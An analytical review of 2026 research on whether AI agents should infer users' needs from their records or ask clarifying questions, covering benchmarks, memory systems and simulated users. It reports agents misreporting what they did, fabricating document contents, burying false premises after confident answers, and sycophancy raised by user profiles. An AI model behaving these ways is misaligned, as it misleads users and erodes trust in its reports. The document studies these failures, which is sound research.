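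Later systems try to predict what people will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained models on a month of phone use by 20 people. The models' predicted sequences of actions were reasonably close to what the person did 17.1% of the time, rising to 26% for the most confident predictions. That is impressive given how many things a person could do next, but much too low for an agent to act on unchecked. Even a correct prediction may not be what the person wants. In one of the paper's examples, someone who has snoozed an alarm three times will probably snooze it again, but they might not want an agent to do it for them.

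*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) has a model read a recording backwards, because later outcomes help explain earlier steps. If the manager opens last quarter's deck, they may want to copy a chart or check an old price, and their next action will probably show which. An agent that has to help when the deck is opened can't wait for this evidence.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that builds on General User Models and learns when a person wants help. Coco treats an accepted offer as a success and a dismissed one as a mistake. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the person then got stuck or kept repeating an operation. In a week-long study with ten people, its F1 score for timing rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the assistant offers unwanted help or misses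 a moment when help is wanted. Timing may be unusually easy to learn because people react to an offer right away, whereas the manager may not find out for weeks that a deck went out with the prices in it.

### Finding facts across many applications

An agent can learn facts by watching the screen, but most tasks also require it to search for them and then act. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the office manager in the television series *The Office*. The computer has 17 web applications, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions. The records are consistent with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and messages to friends. The researchers based the 184 tasks on requests people had made to OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

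The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3%. Opus solved 66% of the tasks that involved one application but only 36% of the 22 that involved seven or more. The scoring explains part of this drop, because missing a single criterion fails the whole task and long tasks have more chances for a miss. With partial credit, Opus scored 87% on the one-application tasks and 68% on those with seven or more.

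In most of these tasks the user's request is explicit, and the difficulty is in finding the facts and completing the steps. In 112 tasks the agent has to do something, such as pay back a friend, and in another 61 it has to look up, compare or add up facts. Only 11 require it to infer a pattern, such as how much Michael usually tips for food deliveries. Opus solved nine of the 11, compared with seven of the 13 tasks that required a single fact. These numbers are small, and the pattern tasks specify which habit to look for. Someone who asks an agent to send a deck doesn't also tell it to check how they usually handle prices.

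Newer models are much better at searching records. With the same harness and connectors, Opus 4.6 scored 41.7% on SlackBench and Opus 5.5 scored 72.7%. The best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80.3%. Three researchers who hadn't worked on the test, and who could use AI tools, averaged 84.5%, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 92%, so the best agent may be about as good as they are. Scores on MyPCBench have probably risen too.

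SlackBench also tests whether an agent recognises when the records don't contain an answer. In 48 of its questions, the answer is unknown, lies outside the period the user specified, or depends on something false. For example, a manager might ask an agent to add "the discount the client accepted" when the client hasn't accepted one. The agent scores only if it declines to answer and gives the right reason. Gemini 4 Argon did this 90% of the time, the same as the human researchers, but GPT-6 Astra managed only 54%. On a quarter of these questions, Astra gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different premise, which would mislead a user who read only the first line.

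### When the agent doesn't look

Even if the records reveal a requirement, an agent may miss it because it doesn't look, looks but doesn't find the relevant fact, or finds it but doesn't see why it matters.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on 205 scenarios in which a simple request comes with a requirement the user hasn't stated. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the agent should first remove internal comments about pricing strategy. The agents controlled a simulated iPhone and could discover what they needed by checking settings, files and calendars, but they couldn't ask the user anything. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

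That figure doesn't estimate how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary use. When an agent passed a draft scenario, a language model made the scenario harder and tried again. The researchers then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. This excluded any that every model passed, which might include many everyday requests. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably do better, although GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%, lower than the 44.9% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.

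Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest, and found that too little exploration was one of the main problems. In one scenario, a user wants captions for a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the iPhone, but the audio was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. The agents could have found this out with one command. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved playing media on another device. In another scenario, 68% of agents archived a batch of old documents without checking their status, including some that were awaiting legal review.

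Giving models more time to think hardly helped. The largest gains were about 1.5 points, and some models did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because an agent that hasn't checked where the lecture is playing can't work it out by thinking longer.

Agents often stopped too early on MyPCBench as well. Jang and colleagues classified failed criteria by cause, and about three quarters of those failures came from agents finishing too soon or never opening an application the task required. Agents invented facts about Michael much less often, in 31 of 884 cases. They stopped early even though they were instructed to check the result before finishing.

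One remedy is to have the agent consider what the user might need before it decides how much to look up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AURA*, using a simulated town with five characters. When a user asks "where is Lin Wei?", the agent first infers that the user may want to know whether she is free to talk. It then rates the gap between the literal question and the likely need from 0 to 1, and a larger gap allows more lookups. In this example it rates the gap at 0.6, which allows three lookups, but it stops after two because it has learned that she is busy.

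On 100 such questions, the system scored 0.80 for addressing the unstated need. An agent that chose its lookups as it went scored 0.73, and one that answered only the literal question scored 0.22. The benefit seems to come from deciding whether to look rather than predicting what to look for, because the system's score rose to 0.83 when the researchers kept the limit on lookups but removed its list of suggested ones. The system did worse than ordinary lookups on questions that hid a longer-term goal. In a separate comparison, human raters judged its answers less accurate, perhaps because it said more than its lookups supported.

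These results come from a small, older model in an environment where it could find any hidden fact with one command. A real office has far more places to look, and when a request leaves the inputs unclear, agents already use more computation without succeeding more often. An instruction to look harder is most useful when it also limits where to look. For the deck, it might limit the search to the attachment, the recipient's address and the last few emails to the client.

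### When the agent looks but doesn't find

Agents often accept the first plausible answer. In one of Li, Mao and colleagues' examples, an agent must identify the last meeting between two collaborators. It finds a meeting in one channel, checks the nearby messages and concludes that this was the last one, but another channel mentions a later meeting. An agent looking for the updated deck could similarly find Tuesday's version in the project folder and miss Wednesday's in an email.

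Agents also confuse a failed search with evidence that something didn't happen. Asked who on the team was reluctant to take on work and often unavailable, some searched for those words, found nothing and declined to answer, but the messages showed one person turning down tasks, going silent for days and missing deadlines. Agents also make the opposite mistake of finding a plan and assuming that someone carried it out. When the researchers asked about a paper section that the team had only proposed, agents made up its contents from related files. If the manager's to-do list includes "make client version without prices", an agent might assume that the latest file is that version and send it without opening it.

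Better search tools and wider access should reduce these failures. An agent can also guard against them by opening the file before sending it, which takes a few seconds.

### When the agent finds a fact but doesn't see why it matters

More access doesn't help an agent that fails to use the information it already has. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a user wants to export a youth sports team's roster for a tournament organiser. The organiser needs only names, ages and emergency contacts, but the files also include the children's home addresses and their parents' phone numbers. Although the agents had all the relevant information, they treated the request as copying a file and exported everything.

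The agent could send the pricing slides for the same reason. It may open the deck, read a slide titled "Internal pricing" and attach the file anyway, because nothing on the slide conflicts with the words of the request. To catch the problem, it has to consider who will receive the deck and what that person should see.

Sometimes people can disagree about the right interpretation. In another scenario, a user who wants fewer distractions while reading has ocean sounds playing in the background. The researchers expected agents to restore the sounds afterwards, reasoning that the user had chosen them. That seems reasonable, but another user might have left them on by accident. An agent's failure to see why a fact matters is harder to measure than its failure to look for the fact, because people have to agree on what the fact implies.

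Current models can often interpret indirect evidence when a question directs them to it. On SlackBench's questions about patterns in people's behaviour, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 83%, compared with 75% for the human researchers. But those questions specified what to look for, such as a colleague who wasn't doing their share. An agent asked to "send the client the updated deck" gets no such hint about the prices.

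## Experiments that compare having context with asking

If context can replace questions, an agent with access to the user's records should do about as well when it can't ask questions as when it can. A proper test would vary both whether the agent has the records and whether it can ask questions, using the same tasks throughout. Researchers have tried versions of each change, but rarely both together.

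### Taking context away

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, with prompts that normally give the full context. For one experiment, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. Human experts graded the work, and GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context.

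GPT-5 couldn't ask anyone for the missing details, so the experiment doesn't show whether a question would have helped. The model is also old now, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines underspecified requests to agents that write research reports. It records whether the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. This record is useful because two agents can make the same wrong guess when only one of them warns the user.

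*π-Bench* is closer to the manager's situation. It has 100 tasks and five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works with the agent over 20 sessions in a shared workspace, and some tasks depend on earlier ones. The tasks contain 524 unstated requirements. If the agent neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually states it. The session continues until every requirement has been met, asked about or stated.

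Three models attempted 30 tasks that depended on earlier sessions, both with and without access to those sessions. Without access, the share of unstated requirements that agents resolved on their own initiative fell by 9.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 78.5% to 64.9%. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points.

The simulated user supplied whatever the agent missed, so the small drop in the second figure mostly shows that agents can follow a requirement once they are told about it. It doesn't mean that history hardly matters to the result, because a real manager might not mention the pricing slides until the client had seen them.

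The score behind the first figure gives an agent equal credit for meeting a requirement unprompted and for asking about it. An appendix separates the two for nine models with their full history. They met 44 to 63% of the requirements unprompted, asked about 8 to 12%, and left 26 to 47% for the user to state. (The paper confusingly labels the ones they asked about "inferred".) For GPT-5.4 the shares were 57%, 12% and 31%, so it asked about only a little over a quarter of the requirements it didn't meet unprompted.

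The researchers didn't publish this split for the runs without history. If agents asked more questions to make up for the lost sessions, their ability to infer fell by more than 9.5 points.

Results also varied with the kind of work. When handing over legal matters, agents satisfied 84.1% of the checklist for the finished work but resolved only 38.1% of the unstated requirements on their own initiative. They could draft the document but often didn't raise missing materials or follow-up steps. In drug design and related tasks, they resolved 84.9% of the unstated requirements, probably because these followed from scientific constraints in the files.

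### Separating what records can answer from what they can't

The most direct test so far is *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University. It labelled every missing detail in 130 phone tasks as either inferable from the user's history or available only by asking. For example, if a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The simulated phone has 26 apps and a log of 3,051 events in the life of one invented person.

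The researchers made the distinction sharper than it usually is in real life. When the history gave mixed evidence, they edited it to support a clear preference. When an answer could be learned only by asking, they chose one that differed from the app's default settings where possible, so that an agent would rarely guess it by luck.

With the full history, Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models tested. It got 76.3% of the inferable details and 51.3% of the ask-only ones right, and completed 47.7% of tasks with everything correct. It asked for only 44% of the details it could not infer. Sometimes agents noticed that a detail was missing but guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In other cases, an agent didn't treat the detail as a choice. One agent had to book a round trip without being given dates, and it kept the ones the app had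 filled in.

More history helped with inference up to a point. Giving Qwen the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, but giving it the full log didn't raise the score further. Longer browsing histories also hadn't helped the agents that Yang and colleagues tested. In iPrefBench, more history led agents to ask fewer questions and skip some they needed to ask. The share of ask-only details that Qwen requested fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

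Ning and colleagues then required the agent to look for gaps that the history couldn't fill and ask about them before starting work. The table shows each model's results before and after this change.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with everything correct | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Inferable details correct | 74.2% → 73.9% | 62.1% → 66.0% |
| Ask-only details correct | 41.5% → 82.0% | 29.4% → 65.0% |
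| Ask-only details requested | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Share of requests that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |
| Questions to the user per task | 0.24 → 1.37 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

Both models already had the full history, so these gains are good evidence that context had not replaced asking. But more than half of what Sonnet requested was unnecessary, which supports the complaint about agents' questions.

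The gain depends on how many details the researchers included that the agent could get only by asking. In this test, 58.5% of tasks had at least one. If only one in ten of a manager's requests has such a gap, the extra step would help much less often, and most of the questions might be a nuisance. The benefit probably also depends on what is missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that clarification would raise success by 15.3 points when the goal is unclear but by 8.1 points when the inputs are unclear, perhaps because an agent can often find the inputs itself.

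### The same task from different people

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept 74 web tasks fixed and varied who asked for them. They invented 44 people in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical users with deadlines. A language model played each person, rewrote the original instruction in that person's words and answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only this conversation. Across nine models, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. It was 0.504 for requests from experts and 0.402 for requests from older adults.

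In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on requirements the user had raised and still got at least one wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user had never raised, so most of the losses weren't caused by users leaving things unsaid. In another 11.2%, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped before the final step, but the scoring counted this as a failure.

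The scoring also penalised agents when the rewritten request changed the task. For example, one older user asked for a nearby gym instead of the three businesses named in the original request. The agent found a gym that satisfied the user but met none of the original requirements. The drop in completion therefore overstates how badly agents served these users.

The breakdown of causes is rough, because it relies on a model's judgement of what the user had raised. Two people checked those judgements, and their agreement with the model was 0.47 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

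Li and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-6 Astra. Showing it the user's profile lowered completion by 0.027 on information tasks and raised it by 0.028 on tasks that required an action, such as booking a room. Requiring it to ask at least one question lowered completion on the rewritten requests from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent asked 2.4 questions per run and took 9.5 more steps, without measurable benefit.

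Forced questions even seemed to hurt when the request was already complete. On the 36 action tasks with their original instructions, the completion rate fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In those five, the simulated user answered with a new constraint, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it.

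When agents chose for themselves whether to ask, they often asked about the wrong things. Of 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably worthwhile, because agents asked most often when the user wanted to review the work first, and they asked mostly to confirm. After asking about an omitted requirement, agents met it in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks.

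The simulated users' answers also caused problems: 78% added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software work, agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, partly because the answers brought in irrelevant information.

Extra questions helped a lot in iPrefBench and not at all in PersonaCUABench, and two differences may explain why. iPrefBench's simulated user had a fixed answer for every detail that the agent could learn only by asking, and 96.6% of the replies that the researchers checked were accurate and complete and contained nothing extra. In PersonaCUABench, missing information caused fewer of the failures, and a question can't help an agent that already knows a requirement but fails to carry it out. The user also often made up the answer.

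### Whether the users were satisfied

The simulated users in PersonaCUABench also rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.04 for the original instructions and between 3.10 and 3.59 for the four groups. Among runs that met every original requirement, 84.1% got a 5 with the original instructions, compared with 62.7% of the 646 runs with rewritten requests. Of those 646 runs, 25.9% got a 3 or lower.

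The simulated user also mistook failures for successes, at first believing that 56% of failed action tasks were done. That fell to 27% once the user saw what had changed on the website. In some of these failures, the agent had stopped at the user's request. In others, it had misreported what it did, which happened in 26% of the action runs that lost points. A manager who reads "Sent without the pricing slides" has little reason to doubt it, so satisfaction on delivery is weak evidence that the agent correctly inferred what the user wanted.

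Two human annotators rated some of the same results. Their scores matched the simulated user's exactly only about 37% of the time, but were within one point in almost 80% of cases.

### Why a profile is weaker evidence than a work history

The profile given to GPT-6 Astra had 37 attributes. Thirty-two were general, such as age bracket, education, income, patience and risk tolerance. The other five depended on the subject of the task and, for food, included diet and cooking skill. Unlike a work history, a list like this describes the kind of person who is asking, not what that person did in similar situations.

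Suppose a manager who wants the pricing slides left out is 1.2 times as likely to have a cautious profile as one who wants them in. By Bayes' rule, learning that the manager is cautious raises the probability that they want the slides left out from 50% to only 55%, whereas their message about keeping the client's attention on the product raised it to 80%. Adding more traits may not help much, because many of them, such as seniority, income and education, are correlated.

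The profiles in PersonaCUABench were even less informative. Li and colleagues built the tasks and the people separately, and they scored completion against the same requirements for all four people who asked for a given task. The agent therefore could not learn from a profile which website or neighbourhood the original instruction had named.

The profile could still help the agent decide how to present its answer. GPT-6 Astra gave experts longer answers on information tasks, and their satisfaction rose by 0.34 points. It gave older adults shorter answers, which met an average of 2.26 requirements instead of 2.61, and their satisfaction didn't improve. This suggests that an agent can rely too heavily on a general description of someone. It is very weak evidence about whether five years of the manager's emails would help, but results from π-Bench and iPrefBench suggest they would, at least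 for details that recur.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

All three tests used language models to play the users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic such users are by comparing 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

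The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and tended not to push back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users also gave higher ratings, and GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulated user more realistic.

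The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people do some of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this gap between simulated and real users may be chance, because the researchers had sorted the tasks using only five runs each. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that tests with a single simulated user would miss.

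Even the people in these studies were playing customers from written instructions, so their conversations showed how people talk to an agent when someone else has decided what they want. A manager who hasn't thought about renewal pricing has no instructions to follow.

Researchers can use simulated users to test whether an agent notices that it needs the number of guests to make a reservation, or whether it can find the user's usual restaurant in a log. They can also compare two agents under nearly the same conditions. But simulated users can't show how much of a burden an interruption is, because they lose nothing by answering a fifth question. They also can't show how often a real person would know the answer, or would notice later that the agent had guessed wrong.

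These flaws could bias the results towards either asking or inference. Asking looks better than it is when the user is patient and has a ready answer, and worse when the user invents constraints. Artificial histories probably make inference look better, as in the browsing tests.

### The comparison that nobody has run properly

A proper test of substitution would give the same agent the same tasks under four conditions: with and without the user's history, and with and without permission to ask. If S is the agent's success rate, the value of asking when the agent has the history is

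S(history, questions) − S(history, no questions).

The value of asking without the history is

S(no history, questions) − S(no history, no questions).

If context replaces questions, the first difference should be close to zero and the second should be clearly positive. If both are large, context and questions supply different information.

No published study with real users seems to have tested all four combinations of having or lacking the user's history and being able or unable to ask questions. Ning and colleagues came closest, but they varied the history and the clarification step in separate experiments, and their agents could always ask. *π-Bench* removed earlier sessions but kept a user who eventually supplied everything. Li and colleagues forced the agent to ask but gave it a profile instead of a history, and never combined the two changes. *Implicit Intelligence* ruled out questions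 and covers only one of the four conditions.

The test should use people's own tasks and records, and users shouldn't volunteer information the agent missed. Each person would check the result afterwards, and preferably again a few weeks later, since some mistakes, such as a leaked price, take time to surface. The researchers would measure how long people spent answering questions and how long they spent fixing wrong guesses. In a further condition, the agent would state its assumptions and carry on, which would show how much of the benefit of asking is available without waiting for an answer.

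Such a study would be expensive, and it would need people willing to let an experimental agent read their work email. That is probably feasible on a small scale, since Shaikh and colleagues found volunteers for something similar. The study would also show how often real requests depend on information missing from the records, a proportion that had to be chosen for iPrefBench.

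## How context produces confident misreadings

In most of the failures so far, an agent missed something or didn't ask about it, but context can also make an agent do worse than it would with none. An agent with no information about the manager might send the deck unchanged or ask about it, while one with a wrong idea of what the manager wants may rebuild the deck around that idea before sending it.

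*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions to test whether assistants overuse what they remember. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between two web protocols, and the assistant should leave cooking out of its answer. Adding memory lowered the assistants' scores by 26 to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. The comparison favors assistants without memory, since they can't bring up the user's cooking. Still, the memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is only a rough guide to what shapes an answer, but this pattern is consistent with the lower scores.

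These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### A habit taken for a wish

Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to help them sleep. An assistant may retrieve that preference because the request is also about music, and suggest fast tracks. The preference is real and up to date, but it isn't what the person wants tonight. In Bayesian terms, the assistant gives too much weight to the prior and too little to the wording of the request. Similarly, an assistant might produce a PDF for a manager who always sends PDFs, even though the manager asked for a deck that the client can edit.

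The music example comes from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* by Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), who showed people and models a request with one stored preference and asked whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or play no part. When it should have played no part, people said so 86% of the time, while the four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. The prompt had told the models to judge whether each memory applied. With several preferences to judge, people got all of them right in 73% of cases and GPT-5 did in 2%.

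### An outdated preference

Many memory systems retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the request, which aren't always the most recent. Suppose the manager wrote "never show this client our internal prices" last year and "they've signed the agreement, so they can see everything" last week. An agent that searches for guidance on the pricing slides will probably find the older message first, because it mentions prices.

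*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user whose taste in food changes. Retrieval by similarity returned old records, such as "spicy Sichuan", that could mislead the agent. An agent that managed its own notes scored 0.18 higher on this user's 20 tasks than the one that relied on retrieval.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model follows an outdated preference after a user changes their mind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 16% of cases when it could read the whole conversation, and in 22% to 49% of cases with each of seven memory systems.

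Retrieving the new preference doesn't solve the problem if the old one comes with it, and the manager's mailbox would contain both messages. One system gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, both versions in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24%. With another system, the same model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both.

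### A preference carried into the wrong setting

A preference can be current and still not apply to the task. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes concise writing needs a team report that has to meet detailed requirements. An assistant that keeps the report short has applied a preference about the user's own reading or writing to a document meant for other people.

An assistant can confidently misread a user when its memory system stores a preference without the setting it applies to. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested assistants that kept notes in files across work and personal sessions. The notes helped the assistants keep up with changing preferences, but not tell the two settings apart. When one user asked in a personal session for one task at a time, that preference carried over into work sessions. The assistants were also worse at following preferences about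 what to do, such as whether to ask before acting, than preferences about how a reply should read. That is a bad sign for agents, since most research on these errors has tested only replies.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models a list of memories and a question from another area of life, then had another model judge whether unrelated memories had distorted the answer. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model, with a median of 53%. Memories about education distorted answers to health questions especially often. When the researchers swapped in memories from other test cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer, so the particular memories caused most of them.

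The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so 53% is not an everyday failure rate. They also ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any of the three answers was bad, which means that between 22% and 53% of individual answers were bad.

### Another person's data taken for the user's

A system that reads a user's mailbox can mistake other people's opinions for the user's. A colleague may forward a note that begins "I never send prices to clients", and a memory system that summarises the thread could record this as the manager's rule. Shared accounts, shared calendars and meeting transcripts that mislabel the speakers carry the same risk. Shaikh and colleagues' system made this kind of error when it took a phishing email for one of the user's interests.

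None of the studies of over-personalisation seems to measure how often models would attribute a colleague's rule to the manager. The closest evidence is about the reverse error. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked models about a third party in a situation parallel to the user's, the models wrongly applied the user's own traits to that person in 45% of cases. This suggests that models don't reliably keep track of whom a fact describes. The reverse error matters at work too. An agent might write to the client in the blunt style the manager prefers, on the assumption that the client likes it as well.

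### The system's own guess stored as fact

Suppose an agent thinks it 80% likely that the manager wants prices left out, and its memory system records "prefers decks without prices". The next session starts from that entry, which omits the 20% chance of error. If the agent then infers a second thing from the entry and a third from the second, each with 80% confidence, the chance that all three guesses are correct is only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The last conclusion may still appear in memory as a plain statement.

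The agent's own work can then seem to confirm its guess. If it sends ten decks without prices and the manager doesn't notice, the folder will contain ten more examples of the supposed preference. They are worthless as evidence, because the agent would have produced them whatever the manager wanted. Counting them is double counting, which is harder to spot here than with a forwarded email because the manager's name is on every deck.

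No published test seems to isolate this error either, though one part of *OP-Bench* comes fairly close. Hu and colleagues invented plausible but false memories and asked questions that assumed they were true. Without any memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for rejecting the false claims. With a memory system that held the user's real history, it scored between 22 and 27. The model was apparently more likely to accept a false claim about the user when it had true facts that resembled it. However, the false claims came from the questions, not from the system's own guesses.

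### A profile that leads the model to agree

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user instead of being accurate. This is a misreading if the user wanted an honest opinion. A manager who asks whether a deck is ready to send probably wants to hear about a problem with the pricing slides, even if the agent's user profile describes the manager as decisive and impatient with objections.

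Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

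With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. A profile compiled from a student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points, while the raw conversations raised it by 12. The profile added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and the raw conversations again added far less. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, and GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

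Part of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could account for much of the difference from the raw conversations. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly.

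Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political issues. Access to the student's conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Better inference can therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher rates of sycophancy with stored beliefs, again on cases chosen to provoke it. The median failure rate was 98%, and even GPT-5.2 failed in 59% of cases. Beliefs can also change answers to factual questions. When Xiang and colleagues added a user's mistaken recollection before such questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%.

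### Why the errors go unnoticed

If an agent misreads what a manager wants from a deck, the deck usually still looks fine, because the agent has done competent work on a slightly different task. The manager is less likely to notice this than an obvious mistake, such as the wrong client's name.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, published in October 2026, shows this for agents that search the literature and write reports. It first examines how three junior researchers reworded questions that a research agent had answered badly. They mostly added the scope of the question, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. The paper then removes these kinds of detail from the questions in three existing tests. With all of them removed, the agents' reports met 26 to 65% less of what the original question required, but their citations were about as accurate as before.

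In one case, the full question asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Checking its references would have revealed little wrong with them.

The table shows how the agents responded to the vaguest questions, with the range across the three tests.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
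|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

In three of the four kinds of degraded question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. The paper suggests that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, in which case the questions that led them to state an assumption were harder to begin with. The scores also don't account for the user's chance to correct a stated assumption.

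These agents had no memory of their users and filled gaps in the questions from their training. As the questions became vaguer, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read. An agent with a user's history could also draw on that history, but it would still have to detect a gap before choosing which source to rely on.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes models failing the same way in simpler tasks, by committing to one reading of an ambiguous question and answering with no sign of doubt. In its example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, and the table gives one for 2018 and another for 2019. The model picks one or combines them without mentioning that there are two.

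Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, that it could ask questions didn't fix this. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so it was slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. Training it on good examples of clarification improved its answers but made it stop asking altogether.

The researchers' training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and penalises it for failing to ask in those cases or for asking when the question is clear. It also scores each clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. After this training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in that test were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its requests for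 clarification were still unnecessary. But the result suggests that models commit to one reading partly because of how they are trained, which developers can change.

Users don't reliably catch these errors. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* at first accepted more than half of the failed action tasks as done, and a task still looks finished after a price has been leaked. A user who has doubts may ask "Are you sure?", but this can backfire. When Xiang and colleagues added that question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average scores fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how it stored its memories. Asking what the answer was based on might work better, since the reply could reveal that the agent relied on last year's message.

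### Whether better memory and stronger models fix this

Supporters of contextual inference can reply that these errors come from crude memory systems and older models, and better design does help with some of them. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each preference with a note of where it applies and whether it still holds. It marks withdrawn preferences instead of deleting them, so the agent can recognise an old preference when it comes up in different words. This design addresses outdated preferences and those applied in the wrong setting, but its case studies don't show how often it works.

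A simpler change is to group memories under headings such as health, finance and family instead of giving the model one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with seven models on the *PersistBench* cases. The table compares grouping with attempts to filter out irrelevant memories before the model sees them.

| Change | Answers distorted by unrelated memories | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
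|---|---|---|
| Group memories by topic (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% |
| Keep only memories similar to the request (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% |
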